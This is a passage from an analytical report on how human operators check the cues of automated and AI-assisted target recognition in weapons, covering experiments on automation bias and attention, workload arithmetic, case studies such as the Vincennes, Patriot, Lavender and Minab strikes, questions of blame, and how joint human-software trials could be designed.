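Real operators may go further and stop looking, much as Strigini and colleagues feared mammogram readers might become less attentive. The formula does not cover this, because an operator who has stopped looking approves every false cue, however good their eyesight.

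An aid's reputation can have a similar effect before anyone has used it. Half of the recommendations in the West Point study came from a source described as having undergone "extensive testing and training", and the rest from one that was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the supposedly well-tested source and in 4.6% with the other. Whether the source was an AI or a human made no significant difference.

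The cadets responded sensibly to the description they had been given, but it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that tests its recogniser thoroughly will presumably tell its gunners so, and they may then check its advice less. More testing could therefore raise the rate at which gunners approve wrong advice, which the safety case depends on.

Greater accuracy usually still makes the whole system safer, because operators have fewer wrong cues to catch. Warden and colleagues found that even imperfect cues improved their students' overall accuracy. But they note that people using highly reliable aids typically do worse than the aids would alone. Their students chose the right object only 92% of the time when the arrow was always correct. Students in the experiment rejected some correct arrows and accepted most of the wrong ones, so adding a person introduced new errors without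 removing many of the machine's.

### What wrong-approval rate should testers assume?

The experiments measured different things, but most allow a rough estimate of how often people ended up with the wrong answer when the machine was wrong. The estimates below include mistakes people would have made without the machine, because those also lead to wrong attacks.

| Participants and task | What they could check | Wrong answers when the machine was wrong |
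|---|---|---|
| Australian cadets, person with a phone | The person, on film | About 6–13% |
| West Point cadets, aircraft | Three known features | About 31% |
| US students, hidden object, picture in view | The object against its picture | 57% |
| Students and online participants, drone task | Only a brief memory | At most 70–78% |
| Australian cadets, person with a camera | The person, on film | About 70–86% |
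| US students, hidden object, arrow or map | The object against a memory | About 87–92% |

The evidence is therefore consistent with almost any value of h from about 0.06 to 0.92. At the low end, the operator's check would cut the software trials needed from 3,000 to fewer than 200, but at the high end more than 2,700 would still be needed.

Most of this variation probably comes from the task rather than the people, since the same Australian cadets appear near both ends of the range. An h of 0.1 to 0.3 seems plausible for a gunner who has a sharp view, a familiar target and a reason to form their own opinion. A range of 0.6 to 0.9 is a more sensible starting point for a gunner who follows a box to a blurred shape. None of these experiments combined a fielded recogniser's false cues with trained gunners and rare targets, so a programme that wants to claim a low h has to measure it for its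 own operators and sensor.

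## What does cueing do to attention, and how much time is left to check?

Cues help operators find the targets that the software marks, but they can make operators more likely to miss the ones it doesn't. When cues arrive faster than operators can check them, operators must either approve some without checking or miss some real targets.

A gunner can look closely at only a small part of a scene at a time, so a box that draws the gunner's eyes to one hillside also draws them away from the rest of the scene. The wrong-approval rate, h, does not measure this loss of attention because it covers only what operators do with false cues. If the software fails to mark an anti-tank team, h does not change, even if the gunner would have spotted the team without the software.

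### Targets without a cue

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested eight US Army personnel and eight civilians, who sat in a small room with hilly terrain displayed on its walls and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display pointed an arrow at every tank and half the mines, but at none of the soldiers. In one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier. It was not cued, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets, and the participants knew that reporting it took priority.

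The arrow made participants much faster at finding mines. But they reported the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier and 53% when it was near a cued tank.

Part of that difference may come from how the trials ended. Participants could report only one object per trial, so anyone who followed the arrow and reported the tank lost the chance to find the device. Someone looking for an uncued soldier searched for longer, and so had more time to come across the device. A real gunner can keep looking after dealing with a cue, at least until the next one arrives.

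Later work supports the idea that cues narrow attention. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a 2024 doctoral thesis, found that task-relevant cues impaired the search for uncued targets. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found that people noticed unexpected targets near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. More reliable software may therefore make operators less likely to notice the targets it misses, just as it can make them less likely to question its cues.

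This can happen even if the aid doesn't mark the image itself. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 non-experts each looked for rare simulated cancers in 300 mammograms, while an aid that was right 67% of the time displayed its messages beside the image. Overall, participants missed more cancers when the aid had not raised an alert. The difference was larger when the aid labelled images without an alert as clear than when it showed no message for them. By analogy, a recogniser that labels a vehicle "civilian truck" might discourage a second look more than one that leaves it unmarked. However, the experiment had no group without an aid, so it can't show whether participants would have found more cancers alone.

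### The Army's 2022 experiment

The US Army experiment in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) found little sign of this narrowing. Forty soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and guarded a checkpoint. In each trial, a figure in camouflage walked towards them among about ten civilians, and they had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each soldier did the task with a yellow box around the approaching figure, with a soft yellow glow around it, and with no aid.

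Neither aid made the soldiers look at the figure sooner or clearly changed how well they told friend from enemy. They reported the civilian in the window about 87% of the time, with no notable difference between the aids. With the box, they waited until the figure was 25 metres away before deciding, instead of about 28. The glow was meant to be less distracting than a box, but soldiers found it more frustrating than having no aid.

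This is only weak evidence that cues are harmless. The civilian appeared in about 80% of trials, always at one of four windows, so the soldiers knew what to expect and where, whereas the nuclear device in the 1998 experiment appeared in only 10% of trials. The approaching figure also came from one of only four places, so a cue could save little searching. And the software was designed to mark three or four civilians at a time as well as the figure, so at least three-quarters of the marks were wrong and the soldiers had good reason to ignore them. The researchers acknowledge all of these limits.

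### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people's miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and it is hard to reduce. But Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when searchers could correct an answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty button presses.

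Cueing makes targets more common among the marked vehicles and rarer among the unmarked ones. In the earlier example of ten missile launchers among 1,000 vehicles, launchers are 1% of all the vehicles but about 15% of the marked ones, so an operator who looks only at cues should be less prone to this kind of miss. But only one of the roughly 940 unmarked vehicles is a launcher, so an operator who searches those is looking for something nearly ten times rarer than in the full set.

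Operators might also reject more false cues when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people distinguish rare targets from other objects about as well as they do common ones, but mainly change by requiring stronger evidence before they call something a target. An operator who becomes stricter in this way will approve fewer false cues but refuse more real targets.

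However, operators may not become stricter if nobody tells them whether their decisions were right. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, including one on spotting road hazards, rarity made people stricter only when they got feedback. In some simpler tasks without feedback, people accepted more doubtful examples as real ones became rarer. A drone operator who seldom learns what a strike hit may be in a similar position.

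One remedy for missed targets is a short run of trials with many targets and feedback, which makes people more willing to report targets afterwards. This might help an operator find the unmarked launcher, but it would probably also raise h.

### Long shifts

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they kept watch, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces a long debate about whether people on watch become worse at seeing targets over time, less willing to report them, or both.

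The answer matters for aided recognition because it can determine whether wrong attacks become less or more likely. An operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 might start a shift by approving 84% of real targets and 16% of false cues (h), then a few hours later approve only 69% of real targets. If the operator has only become more cautious, h has fallen to about 7%. If d′ has dropped to 1, h may have risen to 31%.

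Testers who recorded only how many real targets the operator approved could not tell these cases apart. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same criticism of vigilance research, and adds that many common tasks produce too few false alarms to distinguish between the two explanations. A test of operators would need false cues throughout the shift, including its last hour.

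### When most cues are false

If false cues drive soldiers to switch the system off, as Ratches noted, they lose its help but at least go back to searching for themselves. It would be worse if they left it on and stopped checking properly.

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) reports signs of this among 140 students and online workers, who had to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. For one group, the software marked every tank but also some houses. For the other, it marked only tanks but missed some.

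As the first group saw more falsely marked houses, they missed more tanks, clicked on more houses and spent less time on each picture. Even a fairly small share of false marks made them miss more tanks than they had without an aid. The second group searched for longer as their aid got worse, and never missed significantly more tanks than they had without it. Both groups trusted their aids about equally, so asking soldiers whether they trust an aid may not reveal that it is making them miss tanks.

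Monfort and colleagues suggest that people who saw many false marks stopped searching carefully, but the study's design probably exaggerates the effect. With the least reliable aid, the first group's pictures contained nine tanks in total and 27 marked houses, while the second group's contained 36 tanks. So tanks became rarer as false marks became more common, and rarity alone can make people miss targets. Pictures with fewer tanks also need fewer clicks, which could explain some of the time difference.

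Soldiers in combat would presumably try harder than people paid three dollars for an online task. But if even part of the effect is real, it weakens the engineering case for pairing a low detection threshold with a human operator.

### How many cues can people check?

Suppose two operators each need 30 seconds to check a cue properly, which is enough time to zoom in, compare a second camera's view and look at what surrounds the vehicle. Together they can check 240 cues an hour, and they approve 10% of the false cues they check. If more cues arrive, they check 240 and approve the rest without checking them.

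With r cues an hour, where r is above 240, the wrong-approval rate is h = 1 − 0.9 × 240/r. The last column of the table applies the earlier rule that the software needs 3,000 × h error-free trials:

| Cues per hour | Time available per cue | Cues that get a full check | h | Software trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 seconds | 100% | 0.10 | 300 |
| 240 | 30 seconds | 100% | 0.10 | 300 |
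| 480 | 15 seconds | 50% | 0.55 | 1,650 |
| 960 | 7.5 seconds | 25% | 0.78 | 2,325 |
| 1,920 | 3.75 seconds | 12.5% | 0.89 | about 2,660 |

At 960 cues an hour, the operators approve three-quarters of the cues without fully checking them. A developer who had measured an h of 0.1 at a relaxed pace and run only 300 software trials would have tested the software far too little.

The operators could keep h low by refusing the cues they have no time to check. But at 480 cues an hour they would miss at least half of the real targets, which an army under attack is unlikely to accept.

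They could also give every cue a shorter look. At 1,440 cues an hour, each would get five seconds. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), people took an average of 4.9 seconds to find and select an object that an arrow pointed to. A gunner whose screen jumps straight to the target would be faster, but would still have little time to check whether the cue was right.

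Hourly averages understate the problem because cues don't arrive evenly. If the software marks a column of 20 vehicles at once, the two operators need five minutes to check them all. Cues that arrive one at a time also form queues if their timing is random. One operator who takes 30 seconds per check could in theory handle 120 cues an hour, but a cue waits 15 seconds on average if 60 arrive in an hour and 135 seconds if 108 arrive. Operators may therefore feel pressure to hurry well before they reach their limit.

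In the US Air Force advisers' example, the radar recogniser on a single searching aircraft would produce 4,000 false cues an hour at the looser setting. Checking them at a minute each would take 67 people working without a break. Two people could check the 80 false cues an hour produced at the stricter setting.

Newer tools can suggest targets much faster than people can investigate them. Tucker (2026) reported on one for Defense One in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. A new option every ten seconds would mean 360 an hour. If each were a building, and an analyst needed 20 minutes to establish who was inside, checking them all would occupy 120 analysts. Commanders might request options far less often, so the tool's speed alone does not show that anyone is rushing. The time available for each target also depends on how many options commanders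 request and how many people check them. Armed forces seldom publish those numbers, and accounts conflict on how long officers took to approve machine-suggested targets in Gaza.

### What operators miss without the aid

An aid can also give operators more time to think. Suppose an unaided gunner spends 100 seconds searching for a vehicle and 20 seconds identifying it. A recogniser that makes the search ten times faster, as Ratches reports, cuts it to 10 seconds. If the commander keeps the old pace of two minutes per engagement, the gunner then has 110 seconds for identification. If the commander wants engagements three times faster, as the US Army sought in its ATLAS notice, the gunner still has 30 seconds, which is more than before. If the commander wants them ten times faster, the gunner has only two seconds.

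Operators also make mistakes without an aid. In the 2022 experiment by Warden and colleagues, people who searched a room for one of 32 objects without help took 10.2 seconds and chose the wrong one 18.8% of the time. With an arrow that was always correct, they took about half as long and made errors 7.3% of the time. In the Army's checkpoint experiment, soldiers misjudged 31% of the friendly figures, and having an aid made no clear difference. That figure is high partly because some of the camouflage was an almost even mix of the friendly and enemy patterns.

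Whether an aid helps operators find more targets depends largely on how many targets the software misses. A rough comparison can be made by assuming that an unaided operator finds 70% of rare targets, as in Wolfe's experiment, and that an aided operator approves 90% of the real targets the software marks. The comparison also assumes that cueing reduces the operator's chance of finding an unmarked target by about a quarter, from 70% to 52%, in line with the results of Yeh and colleagues. If the software marks 90% of the targets, the operator and software together find about 86%. If it marks only half, they find about 71%, barely more than the 70% the operator finds alone. These numbers come from very different tasks, but they suggest that narrowed attention matters most when the software misses many targets.

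To find out whether a particular system helps, testers would have to compare the same operators with the aid on and off, in similar scenes, over a full shift, and with cues arriving as fast as they would in use. They would need to measure how often operators approve real targets and false cues, how long operators look at each cue, and how often they find targets the software missed.

The last of these is the hardest to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 72% to 53% at the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly 100 unmarked targets with the aid on and another 100 with it off. On the road with ten launchers, the software misses one launcher per 1,000 vehicles, so the aided half of the test alone would take 100,000 vehicles. Testers could instead plant launchers they know the software will miss. But if they plant too many, launchers stop being rare, and operators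 will probably find more of them than they would in a war.

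## What have wars shown about people approving machine identifications?

In war, crews have both rejected correct machine output and accepted wrong output, the two mistakes that experimenters look for. In 1988 the crew of an American warship overrode correct data from their own system and shot down an airliner. In 2003 American air defence crews accepted their systems' wrong classifications and shot down friendly aircraft. The evidence from Gaza and Iran is more disputed, because neither Israel nor the United States has published full records of how its officers checked targets that software suggested.

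None of these cases can be used to estimate the wrong-approval rate, h, because investigators examine attacks that went wrong but rarely examine occasions when an operator refused a false cue. The cases are more useful as evidence of why checks fail.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radars, displays and missiles. The Aegis recordings show the aircraft was climbing steadily and its transponder, a radio that answers identification signals, was sending a civilian code. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship.

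The captain, Will Rogers, could not see the aircraft. He had symbols on large screens, numbers on small ones, and spoken reports from a crew that was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive readings on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

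Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American military's inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He traced the mistake partly to a military transponder code that an operator had briefly received. The operator had probably left his equipment set to the distance of the airport where the airliner took off, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Once the crew expected an attack, they seem to have interpreted later readings to fit that expectation.

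Fogarty found that Aegis displayed the aircraft's correct altitude and code but did not label it an airliner, so the crew had to work that out from the numbers. Kahn and colleagues go further than these findings when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can cause deaths, but a display that made the climb obvious might have helped the crew more than being told to trust the system.

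The formula f × h leaves out this kind of error. If operators can also attack things the software has not marked, the rate of wrong engagements is f × h + (1 − f) × g, where g is the chance that an operator attacks an unmarked non-target. With an f of 0.01 and an h of 0.1, a g of 0.001 would nearly double the rate, from 0.001 to about 0.002. Locking the weapon unless the software has marked a target would make g zero, but it would also prevent the operator from firing at real targets the software missed.

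### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing the two crew of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of an American F/A-18 on 2 April.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, the criteria for that class were broad enough to fit the Tornado's flight path. The aircraft's transponder did not respond, and the battery had no link to the wider network, which might have helped the crew identify the aircraft. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

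Patriot misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because Patriot was in its automatic firing mode, it then fired without a further command. The officer seems to have meant to prepare for an engagement, not to approve one. A person was in the loop in both shootdowns, but in the second the human action that triggered the launch was the order to ready the launchers.

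The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in 2005. It credited Patriot with engaging all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically, that its operators had been trained to trust the software, and that this approach suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the coalition was fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could kill someone.

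The earlier limit of one wrong engagement per 1,000 non-targets would have been far too loose here. Even if each sortie counts as only one non-target, it would have allowed 41 friendly aircraft to be shot down. Patriot's actual rate was about one wrong engagement per 20,000 sorties, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, helped the Army investigate how Patriot's crews performed. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he wrote that the Army had reacted to more automation by giving crews less training and experience, even though supervising an automated system required more expertise. Much of the training consisted of rote drills. Hawley also reported that tests in the 1980s had already exposed problems with how Patriot classified what it tracked, but that the Army had neither fully fixed them nor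 made sure crews knew about them.

If Hawley is right, the crews' trust came partly from what the Army had taught them. That trust also left them poorly prepared to catch an error. An operator who sees only a symbol labeled "missile" needs either a second source of information or a good knowledge of when the label tends to be wrong. The people at the battery had neither, and the Tornado's crew died as a result.

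### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to select people in Gaza for assassination. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

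One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and several said the main check was whether the person was a man. The army reportedly approved wide use of Lavender after a sample of several hundred names suggested it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

Checking a target's sex can catch an error only when the person marked is a woman. The officers reasoned that a woman must have been marked by mistake because the armed groups had no women in those roles. The check would miss a male teacher with the same name as a fighter, or a male civilian who had been given a fighter's old phone. Even if half of the wrongly marked people had been women, which seems unlikely, an officer who checked nothing else would have had an h of 0.5.

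The Israeli military denied this account, telling The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the reports of approvals in seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin and write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

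These accounts differ on how long officers took, but they are partly compatible. Commanders could have accepted a low confidence level, and some officers could also have approved the resulting names quickly. A lower threshold would also have given reviewers more errors to catch and less time for each name. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

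The system presumably recorded when an officer opened and approved each name, and those records could settle much of the dispute. Israel does not appear to have released them, and no official inquiry has published findings on the approvals. The testimony of six officers is good evidence that some reviews were very short, but it can't establish how common such short reviews were.

### Maven and the Minab school

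On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

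American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. Kahn and colleagues note that before 2026 an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

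Most of what is public about the cause of the strike comes from people who described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises the evidence that this listing was out of date. Satellite images showed separate entrances, a wall between the school and the base, and a playground. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database, and the note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

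Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted those recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter whose title overstates the case against the software, gives further details of Bloomberg's reporting. Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it did not. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

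American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, since officers could have worked on several targets at once and prepared some beforehand. But Bloomberg reported that work on target lists, which had taken hours in earlier wars, took staff minutes.

### What officials deny and what remains unknown

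The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Pentagon officials, Maven does not select targets independently and human commanders decide on strikes. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence showed that its software had caused the school strike. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials told The New York Times early in the investigation that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources.

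These statements are consistent with the claim that Maven recommended the school, because a person can make the final decision about a target that software has listed, and software can help spread a human error. The evidence so far suggests that outdated human intelligence caused the misidentification, and that software and haste made people less likely to catch it. Bloomberg's sources support the claim about software and haste, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

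It is unclear whether Maven assessed the site at all or only copied it from the database. The role of Anthropic's Claude is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether anyone who approved the strike looked at a recent satellite image.

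The full findings might answer these questions, but the Pentagon had not announced a release date by late October. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, an official said that investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and needed more examination. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections.

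The military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the main intelligence databases. These changes could help, but staff who already expected Maven to catch stale records may now check the records even less themselves.

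### What carries over from one system to another

These systems produce errors in different ways. Aegis and Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote, so investigators could read Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and see that they were too broad. Lavender reportedly learned its criteria from data about known fighters. Maven is a collection of intelligence tools, including learned recognisers that search images, but nothing published so far suggests that one of these recognisers mistook the school for a base.

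So error rates can't be carried over. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84%. Those figures are old, and even a perfect vehicle recogniser would not have corrected a database entry about a building.

An earlier set of American strikes in Iraq is a closer example of aided target recognition. Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify where threats might be. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not establish whether the software marked the wrong target or the strike killed someone near a valid one.

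The human side of the problem applies better to target recognition. In most of these cases, the people deciding had little evidence independent of the machine's. Patriot's crew saw a track and a label from the same radar, and an officer at Central Command who checked Maven's recommendation against the main database would have found the same mistake. This is the covariance problem from the earlier arithmetic, except that the shared error comes from a stale record instead of a foggy scene. A gunner who can see a vehicle clearly is less exposed to this problem.

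The Vincennes case shows that having independent sources of information is not enough. The crew had several sources, some of them correct, but under pressure they settled on the wrong one. Teaching operators to distrust software would not have saved the airliner, nor would teaching them to trust it have saved the Tornado, because in both cases they needed to know which particular reading was likely to be wrong.

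### Who takes the blame?

On 16 September 2026 the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses argued AI can shape the decisions leading to a strike while leaving one person formally responsible for the last of them. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and that the person who presses it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

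Mysyshyn argued that pressing a button to approve a machine's identification does not show that the operator exercised judgment. She presented no new measurements, but the Patriot shootdowns support her argument well. It is also compatible with existing American policy, which requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and not just approval.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compared the person in that position to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash. A crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system, because the nearest human operator takes the blame even if they had little control over what happened. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there believed a valve had closed because of an indicator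 light, which showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. Official accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' errors.

The Vincennes inquiry partly fits Elish's description. It attributed much of the accident to the crew, finding that the machine had worked and that they had misread it, although altitude was hard to follow on the ship's displays. However, the Pentagon disciplined nobody, and its review also called for better displays.

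A serious reply to Elish is that an identifiable human decision gives investigators somewhere to start, and that an officer who knows they will have to answer for it may be more careful. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. Software can't commit a crime, since it has no criminal intent. Human Rights Watch therefore argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that fully autonomous weapons could leave nobody legally accountable for an unlawful killing.

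This is a good reason to keep people in the decision, but it does not show that the last person to approve is the right one to blame. An officer who honestly relies on a false record may have committed no crime, and the officer's commander may not have either. The decisions that made the error likely may have come much earlier. In Gaza, according to the account Kahn and colleagues favour, commanders chose the confidence level. Before the Minab strike, senior officials set the pace of the campaign and cut the staff who worked on civilian harm. Identifiable people made those decisions too, and they had far more control over the risk than an officer with minutes to approve a list. Under Douer and Meyer's measure of human influence, that officer's share of the influence might be close to zero.

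People can also blame the software, which protects the institution that chose to use it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The United States called those strikes a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake". Armed forces could make such errors without AI, so removing Maven would not by itself have fixed the process that left a school on a target list.

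To assign responsibility fairly, investigators would need to know what the approving officer saw, how long the officer had to decide, what the software recommended, and who had decided that this was an adequate basis for approval. If they had only the officer's name and the time of approval, they could not tell whether the officer ignored a playground visible on the screen or was never shown one.

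## How can the operator and the software be designed and tested as one system?

Testers can justify giving credit for a human decision if they measure how often ordinary operators, working at a realistic pace, approve the software's false cues. They also have to show that the operator and the software perform better together than either does alone. American test rules now call for much of this but set no limit on wrong approvals. Several design changes might lower the wrong-approval rate, h, but most of the evidence for them comes from civilians, and some changes have made people perform worse.

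### Isolating what the software adds

Suppose gunners with a recogniser fire at 2% of friendly vehicles in one exercise, and gunners without one fire at 4% in another. The recogniser may have halved the errors, or the first exercise may have had better weather or better gunners. Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, pointed out that many factors affect how well imagery analysts and their software perform, so a test has to separate the effect of the software's help from everything else. They described a demonstration project that developed procedures for assessing analysts with and without assistance.

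A test can isolate the effect of marking images by using the same scenes in every condition without showing anyone the same scene twice. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, did this with satellite images and online participants. They put participants in groups of three and rotated the images so that, within each group, each image appeared once with each of two kinds of marking and once with none.

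Military participants are harder to recruit, but it is possible. In *Assessment of machine-assisted target detection*, Klausmann, Peinspipp-Byma and colleagues (1999) ran a vehicle-detection experiment with more than 40 military photo interpreters and more than 100 real images.

### How a joint trial could work

A trial of a recogniser in a gunsight could consist of four runs on matched scenes:

- the software alone, at the low threshold it uses for cueing
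- the software alone, at the stricter threshold it would need as an automatic system
- gunners alone, with the same sight and no cues
- gunners and software together.

The trial should include the stricter setting because an army that doubts its gunners could use it instead of relying on them. The gunners should be a cross-section of those who will use the system, including some newly qualified ones. They should work full shifts, with as little time for each decision as they would have in battle, and some scenes should contain targets that the software fails to mark.

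The false cues should be errors the software made, not boxes a tester drew. Testers can run the software over recorded footage, collect the vehicles it wrongly marks, and insert those clips into the trial at a known rate. The number of different scenes matters as well as the number of decisions. Showing 30 false cues to 20 gunners gives 600 decisions, but if those 30 scenes are easy, all 20 gunners will look better than they are.

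When the software is good, it is hard to test gunners with the right proportion of false cues. If 5% of cues are false, a gunner who handles 60 cues an hour for four hours will see only 12 false ones. To show that h is at most 0.1 while allowing three mistakes, testers need 76 false cues, which would take seven such shifts. They could get them in one shift by making half the cues false, but this would make the gunners more suspicious, so the measured h would probably be too low.

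The trial should report wrong engagements, missed targets and decision time for each run. Some invented results show how to read them, assuming that aided gunners fire only at marked vehicles:

| Run | Wrong engagements per 1,000 non-targets | Real targets missed | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, cueing threshold | 10 | 10% | Under 1 second |
| Software alone, stricter threshold | 2 | 40% | Under 1 second |
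| Gunners alone | 4 | 30% | 60 seconds |
| Gunners and software | 1.5 | 20% | 15 seconds |

These gunners deserve some credit because, with the software's help, they make fewer wrong engagements than the stricter software does and miss half as many targets. But the system still exceeds the earlier limit of one wrong engagement per 1,000 non-targets, so the developer would have to improve the software or the check.

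The trial should also report h separately for easy and difficult scenes. The gunners approved 15% of false cues overall, but that average could combine 5% in clear scenes with 30% in fog or dusk, if 60% of the false cues came from clear scenes and 40% from fog or dusk. Four-fifths of the wrong engagements would then happen in fog or dusk. A developer could claim an h of 0.05 for clear scenes, but the army would need a stronger check or stricter software in fog or dusk.

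### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, or testing under realistic conditions. It requires test organisations to evaluate the human-machine team as well as the AI model. They must consider how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions and "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". A false cue arguably counts as unexpected behaviour, so a trial with false cues would be a natural way to comply. However, the manual doesn't specify how many operators to test or how many errors they may let through.

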